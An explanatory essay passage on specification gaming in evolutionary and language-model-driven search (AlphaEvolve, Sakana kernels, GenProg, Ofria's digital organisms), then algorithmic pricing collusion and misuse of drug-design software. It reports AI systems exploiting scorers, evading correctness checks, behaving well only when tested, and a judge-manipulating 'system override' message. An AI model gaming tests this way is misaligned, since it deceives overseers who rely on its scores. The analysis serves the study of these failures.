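A search run in simulation could not have found the radio, because no programmer would have thought to include the neighboring computers. Bird and Layzell make the general point that whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit, since including everything would make the simulation too slow to run. A search in a standard digital simulation could not have found Thompson's circuit either, because in such a simulation a cell with no connection to the output has no effect on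 it.

Adding detail to a simulation doesn't necessarily help. The Sussex researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuit to have, and the simulated version didn't oscillate. They did reproduce the circuit that depended on the oscilloscope, using a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, but they could do that only because they already knew the oscilloscope mattered.

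Scoring in simulation therefore prevents one class of surprises but creates others, because a simulator has faults of its own. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions that appeared nearly perfect emerged almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score, although such a force would have put severe stress on both in a real landing.

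### Programs that passed the wrong test

Evolved software has shown the same pattern without any physics. The program GenProg repairs faulty code by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each version passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the numbers in the output were out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score because there was nothing left to compare.

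The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria saw behavior that looks even more like deceit in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds eventually began to rise anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

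Ofria then made the test inputs vary in the same way as the normal ones. The organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking the speed of each family line in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. These organisms had no concept of a test, so behaving well only under observation requires neither understanding nor intention.

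Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of 90 submitted stories for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often evolutionary searches go wrong. They do say that the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between the goal researchers intend and the score they write.

### AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians

Language models have since replaced random mutation in many of these searches. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify the better ones, and scores the results with code the user supplies. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a good mathematical object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model could lead to millions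 of trials that each needed little computation.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest. In one improvement, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding weaknesses in the scoring code. In the team's first problem, the goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlap by sampling. Every run eventually produced a wildly irregular function whose overlap the sampling overestimated. The team could tell because the scores exceeded 0.411, an upper bound that mathematicians had already proved. Most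 practical tasks have no proven upper bound that would reveal such an exploit.

Tao's (2025) blog post about the same experiments, *math discovery at scale*, describes a problem that asks for a polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four other corners. The scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. If two corners are $10^{-10}$ apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most $10^{-10}$, so a scorer with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ counts them as equal.

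The team's repairs made the scorers stricter. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each uncertain number with a range guaranteed to contain it and scores the worst case. The "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor, needed the second approach. A program describes the sofa's position only at certain moments, so the sofa might pass through a wall between those moments. The team's scorer therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

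One exploit is closer to the manipulation that worries Armstrong. In some logic puzzles, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that could question a cheaper language model. One message that earned a perfect score, quoted from the paper in a comment under Tao's post, includes the words "a critical system override is now in effect" and an order to tell the truth. A machine that draws random letters would practically never produce such a message, but a language model writes fluent sentences from the start. The score depended on the other model's answers, which text can influence, so an ordinary search found text that influenced them.

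### Sakana's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of them and found they were bogus.

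Sakana then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, lists a common trick of this type. The kernel does nothing, and the test reads its "output" from memory that the evaluation has already used. If the correct answer is still there, the kernel passes, and it runs very fast because it does no work.

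In a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's researchers (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of weak tests. They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with flaws that a program could exploit. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. Some of the flawed tasks had correct outputs so small that rounding errors could swamp them, and others had outputs that barely changed from one random input to the next.

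A factor of 1.49 is still a useful gain, so the search found real improvements as well as false ones. The largest numbers were the least trustworthy, as one would expect when a program keeps whatever scores highest.

### The problem persists in 2026

Better tools have not removed these failures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring code, but one user found that it had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it, so a scorer that checked the length would get a value set by the program being scored. The developers had added a language model that reviews each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. It caught many common ones, but exploits still emerged often during the runs. One participant said that often, when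 they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

Other groups report similar problems with more ordinary software. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model drops from its working memory. The scorer didn't check whether the list of items to keep matched the memory limit, and two evolution runs produced exploits. One exploit involved changing code outside the editable section, which was possible because the software didn't enforce the section's markers. Adding one line to check the list's length closed the gap in the scorer.

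In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote 50 cache-management programs, and all 50 under-reported a value that the evaluation relied on. The apparent improvement of 3% to 5.1% therefore came from programs that broke the rules. In safety research, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintentional specification gaming when Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes for the company's Gemini models. The evolved probes also improved less on the final tests than their search scores had suggested.

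*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program whose score is inflated by an exploit may become the parent of most later programs, which then inherit the exploit. Random mutation has to find an exploit by luck or in small steps, but a language model has learned how test programs work and can write a complete exploit at once. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), finds that many exploits by language models this year look deliberate and that they are involving more steps. The search in Thompson's experiment could fairly be called "dumb", but the word no longer fits when the mutations come from a language model that could also alter a chess game instead of winning it.

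### How far the exploits could reach

These cases show that a simple search with a simple objective can still surprise people. Thompson's objective was a difference between two voltages, and his search used no information about electronics. This supports Armstrong's point that a simple objective is not enough to establish safety.

The cases provide no evidence of severe harm because each exploit affected only things that the test could reach, such as a voltage, a number in a simulator or a file of answers. The search also didn't favor wider effects, since effects that don't change the score give a candidate no advantage. Real damage would most likely happen if a person trusted the score and put the design to use, for example if the navy had installed Feldt's first brake controllers.

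Armstrong's scheme treats testing and implementing as separate steps, but when candidates are scored in the world, each one has to act before anyone knows its score. The program that deleted the answer files did its damage during the test, so a rule against using bad programs afterwards would have come too late. Thompson could safely let a computer try 250,000 unexamined circuits because no setting could damage the chip. Someone who evolves programs on a computer with access to valuable files or the internet has no such guarantee. In that case, safety depends on isolating the test, even if the objective is simple.

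### Which question each repair answers

Exact scorers address Armstrong's first question, whether pernicious policies exist. When the scorer compares distances exactly, a polygon with its corners bunched together no longer scores high, so it is no longer a pernicious policy. Proof checkers are the strictest exact scorers. But a scorer can be exact only when people can state precisely what they want and the result can be calculated exactly, which nobody can do for the speed of a kernel on real hardware.

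Testing under varied conditions addresses the same question. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. Lange and colleagues test each kernel on several kinds of input. Such tests are weaker than exact scoring because nobody can try every condition, and Ofria's organisms got past varied tests by behaving well only some of the time, at random.

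Restricting the candidates addresses Armstrong's second question by making pernicious policies harder to find. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried their first problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. This would exclude the irregular functions for which sampling gave misleading results, though it might also exclude a genuine solution that is unusual.

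Running the search only in simulation limits what the system can test, which is the subject of Armstrong's third question. A radio receiver provides no advantage in a simulator without radio waves, so the search cannot select for one. The search can still exploit bugs in the simulator, and somebody still has to try the finished design in reality.

Reviewing programs before anyone uses them addresses the fourth question, whether the system would implement a pernicious policy. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a separate AI agent read each high-scoring program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies a similar filter to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, it takes the fastest kernel that passed the original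 tests and, if a review finds gaming, rejects it and moves on to the next fastest.

Reviewers make mistakes, and a long search gives them many chances to do so. Lange and colleagues' language-model checkers, which look for ordinary errors in kernels, were right between 73% and 82% of the time. If a reviewer catches 80% of exploits, its mistakes are independent, and the search produces 20 exploits, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. The search is then likely to keep an exploit that gets through with an inflated score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a check that doesn't depend on spotting the exploit. It compares the scores the agent was optimizing with its scores on a set of realistic tasks that it never sees, and a large gap shows that something is wrong.

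## Pricing programs that learn to overcharge

Thompson's evolutionary search tested circuits that could do no damage. A pricing program can learn in a similar way, by trying a price and measuring the profit, but customers pay the prices it tests and the price it settles on. The best-studied pricing programs are tiny, with a single objective, their own seller's profit, and a short list of prices to choose from. In simulations, pairs of them still end up charging far more than the competitive price, although nobody tells them to and they can't communicate. Economists disagree about why. The latest evidence suggests that they overcharge partly because their search is too weak, which counts against the argument that weak search is a protection.

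### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation, and a column for each action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, with later profit counting for a little less. After each action, the program revises one entry:

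$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the seller has just earned and $s'$ is the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts.

In an example with $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, an entry is 6.0, the seller earns 0.32, and the best entry for the new state is 6.4. The bracket equals $0.32+0.95\times6.4=6.4$. The entry moves 15% of the way from 6.0 to 6.4, so it becomes 6.06.

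The program usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. It learns nothing about a price it doesn't try. It also has no model of its customers or its rival, so it treats the rival's price only as part of the state.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two of these programs in a simulated market. The programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each program chooses one of 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table covers $15\times15=225$ states and has 3,375 entries.

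Two benchmark prices help to interpret the results. At the competitive price, about 1.473, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.925, the sellers' joint profit is as high as possible. The collusion index measures where the average price $\bar p$ falls between them:

$$\text{CI}=\frac{\bar p-1.473}{1.925-1.473}.$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In a recent replication, it averaged 0.668, which means an average price of $1.473+0.668\times0.452$, or about 1.775. That price is 20% above the competitive price and raises the seller's margin over cost by 64%.

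Calvano and colleagues used a similar index for profit instead of price, and their sellers averaged 85%. The two results agree well. If both sellers charge 1.775, the profit index is about 87%, because profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level.

In the main experiment, the programs began by choosing prices entirely at random. They still did so 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million. A session ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Adding sellers reduced the overcharging but did not eliminate it. The profit index was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

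### The case that the programs punish undercutting

If both sellers charge a high price of 1.775 and one cuts its price to 1.60, its profit for that period rises from 0.322 to 0.353, while its rival's falls to 0.227. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the other, so high prices shouldn't last unless undercutting brings retaliation later.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, then letting both go back to the rules they had learned. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that had undercut ended up with less profit overall.

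They concluded that the programs had learned a scheme of reward and punishment, which many economists use to distinguish collusion from prices that are high by mistake. Programs priced almost competitively if they had no memory, and so couldn't punish a rival, or if they gave little weight to future profit. After a small forced price cut, both programs often went even lower before recovering, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a stable level. Yet the programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", since nobody designed them to collude.

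On this reading, a program needs only a lookup table to find a harmful policy, test it and carry it out. The policy isn't quite pernicious in Armstrong's sense, because the owner wanted profit and got it, but the objective left out the customers' interests.

### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment reading on 1,024 new pairs of programs. They trained each pair for two million periods, then switched off learning and exploration so that each table became a fixed rule. The original pattern reappeared. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their previous path in 1,006.

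They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel should welcome. In 960 pairs, the rival reacted much as it had to a price cut, dropping its price to about 1.51 before both sellers returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction in 2024. Economic theory allows a rule that punishes any price change, up or down, so this result alone doesn't rule out punishment. It does show that the programs are not reacting specifically to being undercut.

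The fixed tables suggest a simpler explanation. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices determines the next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting pair of prices eventually leads to the same pair or repeating cycle, so prices will return there no matter what disturbs them.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a breakdown. Training does have an effect, since trained pairs return 99% of the time and take about five periods, while pairs of random tables return only 70% of the time and take about 14. But because the programs would return after any disturbance, their return is weak evidence of a threat against undercutting.

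Another test used an opponent that does punish undercutting. It charges a cooperative price until the other seller undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut it within four periods and never regained the higher price. The researchers wrote punishment rules by hand that fitted in a table of the same size, so the table's size was not the obstacle.

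#### New partners

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each program had learned to fit its original partner and had no general strategy for keeping prices high.

In a similar test, Calvano and colleagues had paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit index dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. New partners therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily if the programs keep learning.

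This makes pricing programs hard to check before use, because they overcharge only when running with the partner they trained alongside. Against nine opponents with fixed rules, the trained programs had an average index of only 0.155. A developer who tested one that way would see nearly competitive prices and could easily approve it.

#### The better plan that neither seller tries

Most importantly, these sellers miss profit they could earn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one program's table fixed and calculated the best possible plan against it, accounting for its reaction at every step. A single price cut followed by a return to the old rule lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. It gained 0.035 on average in the first period but lost 0.208 afterwards. The best longer plan, however, raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. At least one seller could have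 done better in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

The programs miss these plans because they explore less as they learn. As exploration fades, the two sellers visit fewer and fewer states. The entries for other states keep their starting values or reflect only a few early trials, and nothing later corrects them. Each program's estimates may therefore be accurate for the prices it keeps charging but badly wrong for the alternatives. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay."

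Estimates of how much the sellers lose from imperfect play still differ. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their sessions were in equilibrium along the path the sellers followed, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this calculation covered changes to one step at a time, whereas theirs lets a seller change its whole plan. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the missed gain was still 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, so the size of the gain in the original experiment is uncertain. The audit also covers only one algorithm in one market model.

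### When a weak search hurts customers

In his second question, Armstrong treats a failure to find policies as a protection, but a weak search protects people only if the policy it gets stuck on is harmless. The pricing programs miss a profitable way to charge less. If one seller had a better search and its rival stayed the same, it would discover that undercutting pays, and its customers would benefit.

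Restricting a pricing program to a short list of outputs doesn't make it much safer either. The program is as confined as a chess engine and can't represent a plan to deceive a customer or copy itself, but it can choose a price close to 1.775, and customers who pay that price lose money.

#### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists call collusion "genuine" if punishment keeps prices high, and "spurious" if the programs fail to discover that undercutting would raise their profits. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that spurious collusion can arise in Q-learning even if every entry in the table starts at zero. Their proof follows one possible history in which all sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. None of them tries undercutting, so they all keep the high price when exploration ends. The probability of this is above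 zero, though the proven minimum may be very small because it counts only that one history. The same argument works for the competitive price, so luck during exploration can decide which price the sellers end up with.

Programs can reach high prices even without any information about their rivals. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied learners that record only their own choices and profits in *The Illusion of Collusion*. Suppose two sellers each earn 0.6 if both charge a high price and 0.3 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Two identical programs that never choose at random will always make the same choice, so neither ever earns 1. They compare 0.6 with 0.3 and settle on the high price.

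Randomness breaks this pattern. If the rival picks each price half the time, the high price earns 0.3 on average and the low one 0.65. Douglas and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners that keep choosing at random never settles on high prices in the long run, that identical deterministic learners always do, and that learners whose randomness fades sometimes do. But permanent randomness reduces a seller's profit, so firms have a reason to avoid the safer design.

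#### Whether better algorithms restore competition

Several results suggest that a stronger search would help customers. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes other work by Abada and colleagues in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied sellers that maximize only immediate profit. Prices fell to the competitive level when the program also updated its estimates for prices it had not charged, using what each would have earned.

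Within the range Calvano and colleagues tested, however, more exploration tended to go with higher profits, up to a point. In the audit, spreading the same amount of training over 200 possible prices instead of 15 reduced the index from 0.64 to 0.23, so learning each option less thoroughly lowered prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also mentions simulations by Hettich in which deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, gave results similar to the original. A modest improvement in search might only help the sellers coordinate more reliably.

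High prices can also arise when no seller fails to optimize. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller that commits to a "no-regret" learner, which in the long run does at least as well as the best single fixed price. A second seller then chooses its own pricing rule to suit that learner. The paper proves that if the second seller is even moderately successful, both sellers will earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue. The second seller can do this without threats, using a fixed mixture of prices that never reacts to the first seller. Very capable sellers might also learn the real punishment schemes that the audit failed to find. Making the programs smarter is therefore an unreliable way to protect customers.

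### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public body in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in the stations' behavior.

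Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the team looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

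Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each individual station would. The idea is that a head office can make adoption cheaper without knowing much about conditions at one station. This method works only if brands that promoted the software didn't also change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

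Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which counts against the idea that the software was simply better at predicting demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), put the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

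The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which would fit gradual learning. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The simulated programs responded to cuts and rises in much the same way, so the stations' behavior looks more like a real deterrent to undercutting.

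These results are good evidence that software can weaken competition, but they don't show how. Several stations in one market may have used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, and a shared supplier could coordinate prices in ways that two separate learners can't. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any software firm or petrol brand.

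#### Whether firms use such learners

The stations were probably not running anything like the programs in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle down with a typical setting. At one period every five minutes, that would take about eight years. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year. Profits in the simulations did begin to rise well before the end of training, and software makers say they train their products on past data first, but the gap is still very large.

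Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no such evidence. This is a reason to doubt that the simulations match real products, though some firms may still use such learners, since firms rarely disclose their methods.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, think a much simpler method is more common. The firm estimates from its own records how sales depend on price, then charges whatever price looks most profitable. The estimate leaves out competitors' prices, which misleads the firm when prices move together. Suppose a firm that raises its price by one unit loses two customers if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if the rival raises its price equally. If the two prices have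 usually risen together, the firm's records will show a loss of one customer, and the firm will think it can safely charge more.

Baek and colleagues prove that this mistake can sustain itself and, in some conditions, push prices to the monopoly level. Prices also rose above the competitive benchmark in simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston. The doubt about Q-learning is therefore less reassuring, because the harm requires only that several sellers make the same error, even without a sophisticated algorithm or long experimentation.

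### What the law reaches

American antitrust law focuses on agreements between competitors. Douglas and colleagues explain that proving a violation often requires some evidence of intentional coordination, which is hard to find if each firm independently installs a program that learns by itself. In 2023, Clark and Ershov reached a similar conclusion about most jurisdictions. Firms that agree to fix prices through software break existing law, but a firm that adopts pricing software on its own generally does not.

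In the largest American case, renters accused RealPage, a Texas company, of helping landlords raise rents together through the pricing software they shared. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, they agreed to change their business practices, and the court had not decided who was right. The case therefore set no precedent on whether using the software was illegal.

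Government lawsuits have also ended in settlements. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop its software from using competitors' private data to set current rents and require any such data used in training to be at least a year old. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Another landlord, Willow Bridge, settled with federal authorities, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

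States have begun to regulate this kind of software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Sellers may not use one as part of a conspiracy, and nobody may coerce a seller into accepting its recommendations. The law also makes antitrust complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

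New York's rule can apply to a shared program even if nobody told it to collude. Neither law clearly covers two shops that each train a separate program on their own sales, which is the situation in the simulations.

The main European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. This covers more than formal contracts, but it doesn't easily cover programs that independently learn to overcharge. Some scholars think existing European law can adapt. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, an official advisory body, suggested stronger measures if evidence of harm emerged, including making firms accused of anticompetitive conduct prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it and extending liability to the companies that supply the software.

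Regulators could also test the programs directly. Calvano and colleagues propose that courts obtain the programs and run them in a replica of the market, and Clark and Ershov suggest flagging any program that punishes price cuts. The audit shows how such tests could mislead. A program may appear to punish a price cut when it would react the same way to a price rise, and it may price competitively against a scripted rival but not against the partner it learned with. A better test would be to train programs together, measure their prices, and then give them new partners.

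Forbidding programs to use competitors' prices would not be enough, since the learners that Douglas and colleagues studied could not see those prices. Staggering price updates may help. Conjeaud and colleagues found that high prices were harder to sustain when sellers updated at different times, although the effect was small for programs that could see a rival's current price. Since 2001, Western Australia has instead required all petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day. The rule was meant to help customers compare prices, but most academic studies link it to higher prices.

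## Molecule and protein design tools in human hands

The main worry with software that designs molecules and proteins is a user who intends harm, whereas a pricing program can harm customers even when its owner only wants profit. Design tools have no goals of their own, and they can't order chemicals, run an experiment or persuade anybody, but a malicious user can supply the goal and do those things. Armstrong's four questions don't cover misuse, so a design tool can pass all four and still be dangerous if misused.

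### A drug-discovery program with its aim reversed

A typical drug-design program proposes candidate molecules, predicts how each would behave in the body, and combines the predictions into a score that guides the search. A medicine has to act on its target without poisoning the patient, so predicted toxicity normally counts against a candidate. Chemists then make and test a few of the highest-scoring candidates.

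In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to explain how people might misuse molecule design software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, made their own program reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, on a 2015 computer, it produced about 40,000 candidates above the threshold they had chosen. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

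These were only predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. They chose not to narrow the list further because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a short commentary on the experiment in 2022 and briefed the White House science office.

### What the reversal shows about objectives

The program's safety depended on one term of its score, and the program could search equally well whichever way the user set it. Urbina told Scientific American that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Similarly, a route planner that can avoid hills for a tired cyclist can find the hilliest route for one in training.

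A program can't steer away from poisons unless it can recognize them. Chris von Csefalvay made a similar point in *A different shade of grey* (2022), a critical response to the experiment, writing that just about anyone who has worked in the field knows that a program built to lower toxicity can also raise it. Deleting the toxicity predictions would make the program less useful to a poisoner, but also worse at designing safe medicines.

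By contrast, anyone can edit the code of the chess engine Stockfish so that it prefers bad positions, and the result is a program that loses at chess. Protection against a tool's own optimisation requires that the output scoring highest on the designer's objective be harmless. Protection against misuse requires the same for every objective a user can give the tool. Stockfish comes close to meeting this second condition because it can output only chess moves, whereas a molecule design tool fails it because it can output poisons as well as medicines.

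In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, a design tool is highly retargetable within chemistry. Much of its value comes from this, because a company wants to use the same program for many diseases.

### The four questions for a tool and its user

A toxic design that the user asked for isn't a pernicious policy in Armstrong's sense. The four questions are still useful if we ask them about the tool and its user together, and about harmful designs instead of unintended ones.

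| Question | The tool's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Do harmful designs exist? | Its search space includes them | Chooses an aim that makes them score high |
| Who can find them? | Searches and ranks candidates | Needs only to run the search |
| Who can test them? | Predicts their properties | Makes and tests them in a laboratory |
| Who would implement them? | Displays a list | Obtains materials, produces the substance and uses it |

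A design tool can't act, and most people can't design a molecule, but neither limit applies when a person uses the tool. An argument that the tool is safe because it can't cause harm therefore has to cover its users too. Whether that argument holds depends on the user, though the software is harmless with almost every chemist who runs it.

The Singapore group's scheme doesn't distinguish a program that designs toxins from AlphaFold, because both would get the same ratings for autonomy, generality and intelligence.

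The tool's lack of goals still provides some protection. Nothing happens until a person decides to do harm, and people, unlike search algorithms, can be deterred by laws, investigations and the prospect of failure. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a nine-measure plan from RAND, an American research organization, that treats public health preparedness partly as a deterrent. An attacker who expects doctors to contain an outbreak quickly has less reason to start one.

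*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid which country they were in while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases suggest that misuse is not purely hypothetical, although hiding a location doesn't prove that someone wants a weapon, and Claude is a general language model rather than a design tool.

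### Whether design was ever the main obstacle

The strongest criticism of the 2022 experiment is that a list of toxic molecules brings almost nobody closer to a weapon. Von Csefalvay calls the likelihood that an AI-generated chemical agent will ever be more than a theoretical threat "very, very low". The models can't reliably judge whether anyone could make a compound at a reasonable cost. A weapon must also meet many practical requirements besides toxicity, and the agents that states already know how to make are lethal enough.

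Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it helps people build weapons.

Simple statistics also make the figure of 40,000 less impressive. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has some property, and a predictor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million candidates, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged candidates have the property. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for the 2022 list. Drug companies face the same problem, so they need laboratories to test the candidates their predictors flag.

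Urbina and Ekins answered only part of this. They called their work a first step in drawing attention to misuse, stressed that the tools "do have a lot of value", and proposed limits on access. They did not show that design had been an obstacle for anyone. Doing so would have required continuing work they had stopped for ethical reasons.

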